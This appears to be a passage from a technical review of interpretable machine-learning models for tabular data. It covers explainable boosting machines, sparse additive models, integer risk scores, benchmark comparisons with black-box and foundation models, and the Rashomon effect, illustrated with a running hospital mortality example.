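EBM training has no penalty for using an extra input or adding an extra step. Under the fixed order, every input gets a tree in every round, and even a useless input will match the remaining errors slightly by chance. Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues (2023), in *GRAND-SLAMIN’ Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, trained EBMs with pairwise terms on an artificial dataset called Madelon and found that they used all 500 inputs, although only 20 carry any information.

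*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out that the bins and trees make every EBM shape function a step function, though with up to 1,024 bins per input, it can have as many as 1,023 steps. Averaging the repeats can also add steps. If four of 16 repeats put a step of 0.8 at age 64, eight put it at 65 and four at 66, the average rises by 0.2 at 64, 0.4 at 65 and 0.2 at 66.

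This may describe the risk better than one sharp step, since the data don't show exactly where it rises. A doctor can also quickly see the general shape of a dense graph, even if checking every step is impractical.

A doctor who expects risk only to rise with creatinine can have the program flatten any dips in the fitted curve. InterpretML recommends doing this after training. If the restriction is applied during training, the program may recreate the dip through a correlated input, where the doctor is less likely to notice it.

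### What a sum can't fit

Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, and taking both adds 2 to a patient's log-odds of dying. In a plain GAM, drug A must add the same amount whether or not the patient takes drug B. Here it should add 0 without drug B and 2 with it, so no choice of single-input functions can be right. With equal numbers of patients in each group, the sum with the smallest squared error is wrong by half a unit for everyone:

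| Patient takes | Correct contribution | Best sum of two functions | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither drug | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Drug A only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Drug B only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both drugs | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

A pairwise term can represent the last column, which makes the model exact. A GAM with pairwise terms is called a GA2M. For two yes/no inputs, the term is a table of four numbers. For two continuous inputs, it is a surface, which software usually draws as a heatmap. An EBM allows up to 64 bins on each axis by default, so one heatmap can have 4,096 cells.

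Pairwise terms also make the other graphs harder to interpret. The pairwise table could hold 0, 0, 0 and 2, and both single-drug functions could be zero, without changing any prediction. A doctor who looked only at the graph for drug A would then think the drug never mattered. Ibrahim and colleagues avoid this with "purification", which moves as much of the effect as possible from the pairwise terms into the single-input functions.

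Some interactions don't show up in the graph of any single input. Suppose that either drug alone adds 2 to the risk, but together they cancel out. Half of the patients on drug A have the extra risk, and so do half of those not on it, so drug A's graph is flat. Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025) argue in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* that such exact cancellation is rare in real data, and that most interactions leave a "footprint" on the inputs involved. Their method first looks for inputs with footprints, then considers only pairs of those inputs. This can save a lot of computation on problems like one they describe from neuroscience, with about 500 observations and 11,000 inputs.

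### Choosing the pairs

With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs, far too many to read. Rich Caruana, one of the EBM's developers, describes the usual solution in lecture slides (Caruana, 2020). The program first trains the single-input functions and freezes them. A quick ranking method called FAST then scores each pair by how well it matches the remaining errors. In the drug example, FAST would find the pattern in the table's last column. The user chooses how many of the top pairs to keep, and the program boosts those in the same way as the single inputs.

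The default number of pairs on InterpretML's manual page is 0.9 times the number of inputs, or 27 heatmaps for a model with 30 inputs. A more recent default is five times the number of inputs, which would mean 150 heatmaps for the same model. A hospital that intends to read its model should set the number of pairs itself.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a black box to choose the interactions in an EBM, a choice that matters a great deal if a hospital can accept only four heatmaps. The paper's program, TabDistill, fits TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a large number of synthetic tables. An explanation method then identifies which inputs TabPFN uses jointly for each case, and the combinations that turn up most often become terms in the EBM. TabPFN has no part in the final predictions,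 so an unfaithful explanation can add an unhelpful term but can't mislead anyone about how the EBM works.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of them versions of their own method, TabDistill, on 79 datasets. Across models with one to eight interactions, TabDistill's average rank, where lower is better, was 3.5 for predicting numbers and 3.1 for predicting classes, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for the standard method. The advantage shrank as the models gained more interactions. Every dataset had fewer than 10 inputs, and therefore at most 36 pairs, so it is unclear how well TabDistill works with thousands of pairs. TabDistill can also choose combinations of three inputs, which don't fit on one heatmap.

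### Hills, valleys and separate curves

Another way to reduce the reading is to simplify each interaction. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, restricts every term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs:

f = a × e^(−d²/2)

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley, and d is the distance from the center, measured in widths. The term adds the full a at the center, 0.61a one width away and 0.01a three widths away. The hill can be tilted and can fall off faster on one side than the other, but eight numbers describe it completely. During training, each axis of the map starts as a weighted average of all the inputs and settles on a single input. The result depends on the random starting point, so the program trains the model ten times and keeps the version that fits the training data best.

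A three-term BAM for survival on the Titanic has a hill for women in first class, a valley for adults in third class and a small hill for women traveling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms add 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a constant of −0.010. The valley accounts for almost all of the resulting score of −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival.

Koike compared BAMs of 15 terms with EBMs on six datasets, using default settings for the EBMs:

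| Dataset | Measure | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California house prices | Error | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bikeshare (hourly bike rentals) | Error | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| White wine quality | Error | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival | AUC | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult (income) | AUC | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

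BAM recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of pairwise terms on Bikeshare, where the effect of the hour depends heavily on the kind of day. On four of the other datasets it did slightly worse than an EBM without pairwise terms, and its lead on the Titanic data is too small to mean much. So its simpler pictures are useful mainly where interactions are strong. The pictures also overlap, with sex and class each appearing in two of the three Titanic terms, so a reader who wants the total effect of either has to combine two maps.

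*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces heatmaps with extra curves. Its models, called CALMs, can give an input several shape functions and choose between them using simple conditions on other inputs. In the drug example, drug A would add 0 for patients not taking drug B and 2 for patients taking it. In the Bikeshare model, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The program finds the conditions by training a black box and looking for inputs whose effects vary from case to case, then fits the curves with an EBM.

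On 24 datasets, CALMs never performed clearly worse than a GAM without interactions. Compared with EBMs with pairwise terms, they were clearly better on one dataset, clearly worse on 11 and about equal on the other 12. They added about eight curves on average, while the EBMs added 14 or 15 heatmaps.

A CALM graph for one feature can leave out part of that feature's effect. Moving the time from 6 a.m. to 7 a.m. in the Bikeshare model also switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that don't appear in the curve for the hour. The graph marks such points with a dotted line. In a test, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM graphs and 34% using a GA2M's curve and heatmaps. All participants saw the two formats in the same order, so practice may have affected the difference.

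### Switching terms off

GRAND-SLAMIN, the program from Ibrahim and colleagues, gives each single-input function and each pairwise term a gate z that is either 1 (in the model) or 0 (out). It tries to minimize

average loss + λ × (open single-input gates + α × open pairwise gates)

If α is 2, a pairwise term must lower the average loss twice as much as a single-input function to be worth including. This penalty is similar to FastSparse's, but it applies to each whole function, however complicated, instead of each step.

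FastSparse searches by adding and swapping features. GRAND-SLAMIN uses gradient training, the method used to train neural networks, which improves a model through many tiny adjustments. Each term has a gate that includes it at 1 and drops it at 0. A gate limited to those two values can't be adjusted gradually, so during training the gates can take any value in between, and an extra penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1. Once a gate reaches 0, the program stops computing that term, which made training up to ten times faster.

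Users can also require "strong hierarchy", which allows a pairwise term only if both of its inputs have open gates of their own. This tends to reduce the number of inputs, since an input can't enter through a pair alone. But for the two drugs that cancel out, the model would have to incur the penalty for two flat graphs before it could include the interaction.

On Madelon, GRAND-SLAMIN typically used 26 of the 500 inputs without a hierarchy rule and 19 with a weaker rule that requires only one of the two gates to be open. It had a higher AUC than EBMs with pairwise terms on 10 of 14 datasets, though often by very little, and six of its 14 AUCs came from versions with a hierarchy rule. Without such a rule, it used every available input on nine of the 14 datasets. On bankruptcy data with 95 inputs, strong hierarchy cut the number used to 7, but the AUC was 0.905, compared with 0.939 for the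 EBM. The number of inputs used also varied by about 16 between runs, so the selection was unstable.

GRAND-SLAMIN builds its functions from "soft" trees, which send each case partly down both branches. The resulting curves are smooth, so a doctor can't read off a cutoff such as 30 breaths a minute.

### One neural network per input

A neural additive model uses a separate small neural network as the shape function for each input and adds up their outputs. Gradient descent trains all the networks together. Each network may have thousands of weights, but people can understand the model without reading them, because a network with one input and one output can be plotted as a curve.

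The basic design has no pairwise terms and doesn't penalize the use of more inputs, so the reader gets one curve for every input. GAMI-Net, a related program, adds pairwise terms and removes weak ones after training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its shape functions had about 100 times as many parameters as those in their own method, and that it took 25 times as long to train on Madelon. Hung and colleagues also use small networks, but select the inputs first. One version of their method feeds all the interacting inputs into one shared network. If there are more than two, no single graph can show what that network does, so that part of the model is a black box again. The other version allows only pairwise interactions.

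### Fewer inputs, fewer steps

Like FastSparse, *FAST* (Liu and Mazumder, 2024) fits staircases. It is unrelated to the FAST method for ranking pairs. It minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the total height of all the steps, up or down. The breathing staircase in the hospital model has steps of 0.4 and 0.5, so its penalty is 0.9 times the penalty weight. Splitting the 0.5 step into five steps of 0.1 would leave this penalty unchanged, whereas FastSparse would penalize the four extra steps. FAST's penalty also shrinks steps, as the lasso does. An optional second penalty applies to each input in the model, however many steps it has.

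EBMs train slowly because they make small corrections one after another. FAST estimates which input would improve the model most and refits that input's entire staircase at once. On a British air pollution dataset with 9.2 million rows and 14 inputs, FAST took 43 seconds, while an EBM took almost four hours to reach the same error. On smaller datasets, FAST was often about ten times faster.

Liu and Mazumder also tested models limited to between 2 and 10 inputs on 20 datasets. Shortening an EBM by ranking its inputs by importance and retraining with the top few gave an average error 23% to 49% higher than FAST's. This is partly because correlated inputs split their importance. If a dataset lists age in both years and months, each looks half as important as age really is, so both may be dropped. FastSparse's error was 132% higher than FAST's with two inputs and 48% higher with ten. But the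 test limited the number of inputs, which FAST controls directly, whereas FastSparse keeps the number of steps low. The outcomes were also continuous, and FastSparse was designed for yes/no outcomes.

Another experiment lowered house prices by $20,000 in every district with a median income above $40,000. Both FAST and an EBM showed the drop clearly. After ten inputs correlated with income were added, the EBM spread the drop over all of them, making it hard to see, while FAST's income graph still showed it. FAST is quick and its graphs are clear, but it has no pairwise terms. Its formula is also for continuous outcomes, so it isn't ready for yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient will die.

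*FlagGAM* limits the steps more strictly. For a yes/no outcome, each numerical input can have at most one low cutoff and one high cutoff. The program tries up to 18 cutoffs per input, tests whether the outcome is unusually common or rare beyond each one, and keeps the strongest on each side. A logistic regression then sets how much each cutoff adds. In data on a chronic liver disease, 58% of patients with bilirubin of 5.94 or more had reached the final stage, compared with 35% of all patients. The normal range ends at 1.2, so 5.94 is not the point where concern should begin.

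FlagGAM's AUC was between 0.003 and 0.017 lower than that of EBMs without pairs on six datasets. It handled missing values better, because a missing value triggers no cutoff. When the researchers deleted half of the test entries on three of the datasets, the average AUC fell by 0.039 for FlagGAM and 0.052 for the EBMs, which left their AUCs about equal. However, they deleted entries at random, whereas in a hospital a test result is often missing because a doctor saw no need for the test or had no time to order it, and these two cases carry very different risks.

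### Whole-number points

Risk scores, with their few whole-number points, go furthest in reducing what people have to read. The obvious way to make one is to fit a logistic regression and round the coefficients, but this can badly distort the model. Here is the result for the invented hospital model, with the risk for the 70-year-old who meets all four conditions:

| Term | Original | Rounded | Multiplied by 5, then rounded |
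| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | −2.0 | −2 | −10 |
| Age 65 or over | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Creatinine 1.5 or over | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Breathing rate 20 or over | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Breathing rate 30 or over | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Risk for the 70-year-old | 57% | 50% or 73% | 55% or 60% |

Plain rounding removes the first breathing step and makes creatinine as important as age. The errors can also add up, so if the 0.5 becomes 1, the patient's score is too high by 0.7. Multiplying by 5 before rounding keeps more detail, and a printed table can convert the totals back into risks. But rounding each number separately still ignores how the errors combine, and the best conditions for a model with decimals may not be best for one with whole numbers.

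A program can instead search for the points directly. If there are 50 candidate conditions and the score may use five of them, each worth between −5 and 5 points, there are about 200 billion possible scores. RiskSLIM, which Berk Ustun and Rudin developed, looks for the one with the lowest logistic loss plus a fixed penalty per condition. It uses tangents, as FastSparse does, but for the whole model at once. A solver finds the best whole-number points under an approximation of the loss made of flat planes. RiskSLIM then calculates the true loss at those points, adds a plane there to improve the approximation, and repeats. The planes never lie above the true loss, so the solver can prove how close the score is to the best possible one. The proof can take a long time when there are many candidate conditions.

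FasterRisk, a later program from Rudin's group, runs faster but doesn't provide that proof. It first finds a good small model with decimal coefficients, then swaps conditions to collect other models that fit almost as well. For each model, it tries several multipliers and rounds the coefficients one at a time, accounting for earlier rounding errors. In the hospital model, after 0.8 and 0.6 are rounded up, rounding 0.5 down could help offset the increases. Users can choose among the resulting scores, so a doctor can reject one that relies on a test the hospital rarely orders.

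Neither program finds interactions by itself. An analyst who suspects that two drugs are dangerous together has to supply "takes both drugs" as a candidate condition.

### What each method leaves to read

| Method | Number of terms | Steps or curves | Interactions | Training speed | Enforces sparsity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastSparse | Only inputs with a surviving step | Few steps | None | Seconds | Yes, per step |
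| EBM | One per input, plus chosen pairs | Many small steps | Ranked pairs | Seconds to hours | No |
| CALM | One graph per input, often with several curves | Many small steps | Separate curves by condition | Typically about 20 seconds | Limits curves, not inputs |
| BAM | Set by the user | Smooth hills and valleys | In almost every term | Ten training runs per model | Yes, fixed number of terms |
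| GRAND-SLAMIN | Only terms with open gates | Smooth curves | Pairs, chosen in training | 20 times faster than an EBM on Madelon | Yes, per term |
| Neural additive model | One per input | Usually smooth curves | None in the basic design | Slow in related programs | No |
| FAST segmentation | One per input, or a set limit | Steps | None | Under a minute for 9 million rows | Optional, per input |
| FlagGAM | Up to two cutoffs per numerical input | One or two steps | None | At most 18 cutoffs to test per input | Limits steps, not inputs |
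| RiskSLIM | A few conditions | Whole-number steps | Only if supplied | Can be slow | Yes, per condition |
| FasterRisk | A few conditions | Whole-number steps | Only if supplied | Faster than RiskSLIM | Yes, set limit |

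## How much accuracy is lost?

Claims that readable models lose no accuracy often mix up three comparisons: GAMs against black boxes, sparse GAMs against dense ones, and readable models against one another. The large benchmarks mostly compare GAMs with black boxes, and the GAM is nearly always dense, such as an EBM. On yes/no questions, a tuned EBM's AUC is usually within 0.01 of that of good boosted trees. Evidence is much scarcer for models short enough to fit on an index card.

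### GAMs against black boxes

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), by Kruschel and colleagues, who also ran the study of shape plots, found that GAMs were competitive with black boxes in accuracy. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study's design. It compared seven kinds of GAM with five black boxes (random forests, two neural networks, and the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost) and two simpler models (linear or logistic regression, and decision trees). Ten of the datasets had yes/no outcomes and ten had continuous ones.

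Twenty datasets are too few to rule out a real difference. If a black box beat a GAM on 70% of all datasets, it would win on five or fewer in a random sample of ten about 15% of the time.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and stricter test in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, datasets with too few cases, and tables made from images or text, including at least 16 of handwritten digits or letters. They tested 16 models, most with both default settings and 200 random combinations of settings.

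TabArena ranks models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points by beating other models on a dataset, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it 91% of the time. Erickson and colleagues set the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned and ensembled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 |
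| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1489 |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 |

"Ensembled" means that the final prediction combines several versions of the same model with different settings. The EBM ranked 11th of 16 models when each was represented by its best version.

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM were nearly tied. Tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM's rating and 90 to the EBM's. That gave LightGBM a 240-point lead, so the EBM should beat it on only about one dataset in five. A study could therefore find parity between these two models because it used default settings.

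Even the score of 1292 may overstate how well readable models perform. Ensembles usually average their members' probabilities, and an average of several GAMs' probabilities generally isn't a GAM, although an average of their log-odds is. Without ensembling, the tuned EBM scored 1236. A few EBM runs also exceeded the one-hour training limit. The EBM's own developers supplied the range of settings to try, so the TabArena team doesn't seem to have put it at a disadvantage, even though several members had developed rival models, including RealMLP, which came first.

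An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. On at least 22 of the 30 yes/no datasets, the tuned and ensembled EBM's AUC was either higher than LightGBM's or less than 0.01 below it. These six datasets show the range:

| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-commerce shipping | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Data scientists changing jobs | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.804 | 0.805 |
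| Customers leaving a bank | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Coupon offers to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Employee access requests at Amazon | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.883 |

On the bank data, the EBM closed almost all of the accuracy gap between logistic regression and LightGBM. On the coupon data, it closed about two-thirds of the gap and misordered 38 more pairs per thousand than LightGBM. On the Amazon data, where every input is categorical, it was less accurate than logistic regression.

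The EBM sometimes lost more accuracy when the outcome was continuous. Its typical error was 18% higher than LightGBM's for diamond prices and 33% higher for airfoil noise, though slightly lower for healthcare insurance expenses. Thirteen of the 51 datasets have continuous outcomes, so the overall ratings are a poor guide for a hospital that only wants to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will die.

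TabArena also doesn't directly test Rudin's claim that readable models do as well as black boxes once someone has prepared the data carefully. Erickson and colleagues used each dataset largely as they found it, and they say constructing better inputs could change the ranking.

A GAM placed higher on TALENT, a benchmark with 300 datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a new model, CoGA2M, which fits splines (curves made of short pieces that join at points called knots). It combines splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots for each input, so it can follow both broad trends and fine detail, and it multiplies splines together to make a surface for every pair of inputs. CoGA2M came seventh of 32 models on yes/no outcomes and again on outcomes with more than two classes. It came 11th of 29 on continuous outcomes, just outside the "top third" that the paper claims.

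CoGA2M might have done better if Dimitriadis and colleagues had tuned it and coded categories differently. They followed TALENT in coding categories such as "nurse", "teacher" and "plumber" as evenly spaced numbers, which gives them an order they don't have. But TALENT is also a less strict test than TabArena, since only 39 of its 300 datasets meet TabArena's standards. On average, CoGA2M was only slightly better than a plain neural network, and the leading models' results looked similar.

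CoGA2M also shows that an additive model isn't necessarily easy to read. With 30 inputs, it has 30 curves and 435 surfaces, one for each pair of inputs. It applies a lasso-style penalty, but has no separate step to select which pairs to keep.

### Tabular foundation models

Both benchmarks are already somewhat behind the best black boxes, which now include tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A user gives it a new dataset and the cases to predict, and it returns predictions in one pass without further training.

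TabPFNv2 was the strongest of these on small datasets when TabArena began. Its AUC was higher than the EBM's by 0.001 on the shipping data, 0.010 on the bank data and 0.013 on data from a marketing campaign. Its successor handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 inputs. The successor's developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) that it beat XGBoost on every small or medium-sized classification dataset in TabArena and on 87% of the larger ones.

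That comparison used XGBoost's default settings, which are easier to beat than tuned ones. But default XGBoost's original TabArena rating of 1229 is between those of the default and tuned EBMs, so TabPFN-2.5 would probably beat an EBM on most of the same datasets too. Its margin could be small, though, since a lead of 0.001 counts as a win.

Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, included two newer models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. For each of the 51 TabArena datasets, they used validation data to choose the best foundation model and the best of the other models, which included boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and the EBM. The foundation model then did better on about 40 datasets.

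This weakens older claims of parity but doesn't make them false. A GAM that matched XGBoost in 2020 still matches it, so a bank choosing between those two can rely on the old result. But XGBoost is no longer the best available black box, so a claim that readable models lose no accuracy needs to name the black box used for comparison.

Herre and colleagues examined hundreds of dataset properties, such as size, missing values and correlation between inputs, to see whether any could predict when foundation models would outperform other models. Only one was reliably associated with the performance gap. Predictions based on it identified the better kind of model 76% of the time, while always choosing the foundation model was right 78% of the time. With only 51 datasets, the study may have missed weaker patterns, but for now a hospital has to try both kinds of model to find out which works better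 on its data.

Some researchers are using foundation models to build readable models. TabDistill, for example, uses TabPFN to choose an EBM's interactions. Prior Labs sells a way to convert TabPFN-2.5 into a small neural network or a collection of decision trees. The company suggests this for organizations whose interpretability or regulatory requirements make it hard to change the type of model they use. The converted model is much faster, but a large collection of trees is still a black box. The company says its method could produce other types of model, which might include GAMs. A GAM made this way could learn from TabPFN's predictions, but it still couldn't represent patterns that a sum can't fit.

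### Data unlike the training data

Benchmarks usually test a model on data drawn at random from the same source as its training data. A hospital's future patients may differ from its past ones, and Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest that additive models handle such differences better.

Suppose a hospital's records include many patients over 65 and many who breathe 30 times a minute, but no patients over 65 who breathe that fast. An additive model can learn the two effects separately and add them. A more flexible model doesn't assume that the effects add, so the records do little to determine its prediction for such a patient. But the sum will be wrong if age and fast breathing interact.

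To test the idea, Dimitriadis and colleagues took datasets with continuous outcomes and only numerical inputs. They used a search program to find a region inside each dataset that was hard to predict from the remaining data. They left that region out of training, then tested CoGA2M and LightGBM on it. They scored both models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

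On 22 datasets, CoGA2M's R² fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49), and it fell less on 18 of the 22. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the datasets, gave a p-value of 0.006.

The average benefit is larger than the typical one. The median difference was 0.12, and two datasets accounted for 62% of the total. On one of them, laptop prices, LightGBM's R² was −2.36 and CoGA2M's was −0.01, so CoGA2M scored higher even though it was no more accurate than always predicting the mean price.

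The result also depends heavily on which datasets are included. Dimitriadis and colleagues began with 40 and excluded 18, including those where both models had a negative R². On two of the excluded datasets, cpu-act and cpu-small, CoGA2M's R² was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was between −5 and −6 on both. Adding these two back would turn CoGA2M's average advantage of 0.25 into a disadvantage of more than 13. Leaving out data that neither model can predict is reasonable, but a hospital would want to know that CoGA2M's predictions can be this inaccurate.

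Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute much of the result to the smoothness of splines. Yet their settings give the penalty for rough curves a weight of zero, so any smoothness has to come from the splines themselves. They compared the splines only with LightGBM and didn't include an EBM, which is additive but not smooth, so the test can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of additivity. The test also didn't cover yes/no outcomes, or correlations that change, as when a new hospital orders a blood test for different reasons.

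None of this shows how a sparse staircase would behave. A staircase stays flat beyond its last step, so it can't move to an extreme value there as a curve can, but it would also miss any further rise in risk.

### Readable models against one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared readable models on 216 datasets, 137 with continuous outcomes and 79 with yes/no outcomes. Tuning and four-fold cross-validation took more than 700,000 training runs.

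For continuous outcomes, the ranking was clear. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, did best. For yes/no outcomes, the seven methods were logistic regression, EBMs, a GAM made of neural networks, ordinary decision trees, provably optimal sparse trees, naive Bayes and nearest neighbors. Their results overlapped heavily, with no stable ranking. Dataset properties helped little in predicting which method would do best, much as Herre and colleagues found for foundation models.

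This is mildly good news for someone who needs a short model, since a simple method may well match an EBM on a particular yes/no problem. But Billa and colleagues didn't test a black box, so a tie among readable models doesn't show that any of them matches one. They also deleted columns and rows with missing values, which are common in medical records.

Billa and colleagues use the term "interpretability tax" for the much longer training times of methods that explicitly search for sparse models. FastSparse trains in a few seconds, which suggests that GAMs can avoid most of this extra time, but Billa and colleagues did not include FastSparse or any other sparse GAM in their comparison.

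### Sparse GAMs against dense ones

TabArena doesn't include a sparse GAM, and CoGA2M is far from sparse. Most of the evidence on very short models comes from papers that introduce a new method, and Billa and colleagues warn that such comparisons can favor the new method.

The results are mixed. FastSparse's 19-step credit model was nearly as accurate as the best black boxes, and FlagGAM and BAM were usually only slightly less accurate than EBMs without pairwise terms. GRAND-SLAMIN lost more accuracy when it cut a bankruptcy model to 7 inputs.

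A short model should lose the most accuracy when many inputs each contribute a little. One TabArena dataset, from a drug-discovery competition, has 1,776 inputs. A model with ten steps can use at most ten of them, and if the useful information is spread over hundreds, no search method can make up for the missing inputs. Ten steps may be enough if two or three inputs carry most of the information.

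A hospital can measure both kinds of loss on its own data by fitting a black box, an EBM and a series of FastSparse models with different numbers of steps. Suppose the black box has an AUC of 0.85, the EBM 0.845 and a ten-step model 0.82. Most of the loss then comes from making the model short, and using 20 steps might recover much of it. If the EBM also scores only 0.82, extra steps are unlikely to help much, and the hospital would need better inputs or a model that can handle more complicated interactions.

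### How to judge a gap

Suppose the hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom died. The GAM has an AUC of 0.80 and the black box 0.81. By a standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the GAM's AUC runs from about 0.75 to 0.85. Even with 10,000 patients and 1,000 deaths, it would run from 0.78 to 0.82.

These intervals overstate the doubt about the difference, because both models scored the same patients and an unusually difficult group lowers both AUCs. The hospital should resample its patients many times, calculate both AUCs each time and measure how much the gap varies. A black box that leads by 0.003 in nearly every sample probably has a real advantage, even if each AUC varies by 0.02.

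A fair comparison also requires equal effort on both models. If an analyst spends a month refining the GAM and runs the black box with default settings, a tie is little evidence that the GAM is as accurate. Refining only the black box would be just as unfair. The hospital should give both models the same inputs and the same number of tuning attempts, and should not use the test patients' data until both models are final.

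A real gap may still be too small to matter. Suppose the hospital wants to flag patients for closer monitoring and can accept false alarms for 90 of the 900 survivors. If the scores of those who died and those who survived form bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.80 will flag 46 of the 100 who died. A model with an AUC of 0.81 will flag 48, or two more per thousand admissions. Whether that gain outweighs the ability to catch a mistyped creatinine value depends on how often clerks mistype it and how often a doctor notices.

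But AUC averages over every possible threshold, and the hospital will use only one. If the scores of patients who died are one and a half times as spread out as those of survivors, a model with an AUC of 0.79 will flag 55 of the 100. That makes it the best of the three models for this purpose, even though it has the lowest AUC. The hospital should count the deaths and false alarms at the threshold it intends to use, instead of choosing the model with the highest AUC.

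The same difference in AUC is also a larger proportional change in mistakes near the top of the scale. In the airline data, the EBM misordered 14 of every thousand pairs and LightGBM five. That AUC gap of 0.009 is nearly a threefold difference in mistakes, whereas going from 0.80 to 0.81 removes only one mistake in 20.

If the threshold is a predicted risk, such as 20%, calibration matters too. A model that overstates every patient's log-odds by 0.5 will flag everyone whose real risk is above 13%. TabArena's main ranking doesn't reflect this error in yes/no tasks because it uses AUC. The TALENT comparison used accuracy, the share of correct predictions, which is even less informative when the outcome is rare. If 10% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate but identifies none of the patients who die.

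## Why can a small model match a large one?

In a 2001 essay, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. Benchmark results since then suggest that this often isn't true of tabular data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, finds a likely reason in the same essay, where Breiman noted that a dataset often has many different models with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

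### The set of good models

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is close to the best:

loss of the model ≤ lowest loss in the class + θ

The analyst chooses the tolerance θ. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of 21% or less is in the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

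Models in the set can work very differently. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained several kinds of model on the FICO credit data. They then scrambled one input at a time and measured how much the loss rose:

| Model | AUC | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 18% | 1% | 3% |
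| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The boosted trees depend mainly on the outside risk estimate, which the additive model hardly needs. Two much smaller models also do about as well. A seven-leaf decision tree, which relies entirely on interactions, and FastSparse's 19-step GAM, which has none, are each right about 72% of the time.

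### Why a simple model is likely to be in it

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) begins with an artificial case. If 1% of a class of 100,000 complicated models are good, and the "simple" models are 526 drawn at random from that class, the chance that at least one simple model is good is over 99%.

In practice, simple models aren't a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a version with two conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's scores can change its loss only a little. Every good complicated model must also have a simple one nearby.

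A staircase can meet the second condition for a single curve. If a shape function climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, a staircase with five levels can stay within 0.1 of it everywhere. Under the logistic loss, changing a score by 0.1 changes the loss for that case by at most 0.1, so if the smooth model's loss is at least 0.1 below the Rashomon set's limit, the staircase is in the set too. A larger set must contain more simple models. But errors can add up across inputs, so with 20 inputs, each off by 0.1, a patient's score could be off by 2.

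Semenova and colleagues tested this on 38 public classification datasets. They couldn't measure the Rashomon set of every kind of model, so they sampled 250,000 decision trees for each split of the data and estimated the Rashomon ratio as the share with error within five percentage points of the best. They also trained five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees. On every dataset with a large ratio, all five had similar accuracy, within about five points, and did about as well on new data as on the training data.

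A "large" ratio here meant that about one tree in 10^39 was good. A random sample of simple models would almost certainly miss all the good ones, so the argument depends on the covering condition, which is hard to check for most real datasets. Treating models within five points of each other as tied is also a loose standard for a bank that cares about a one-point difference.

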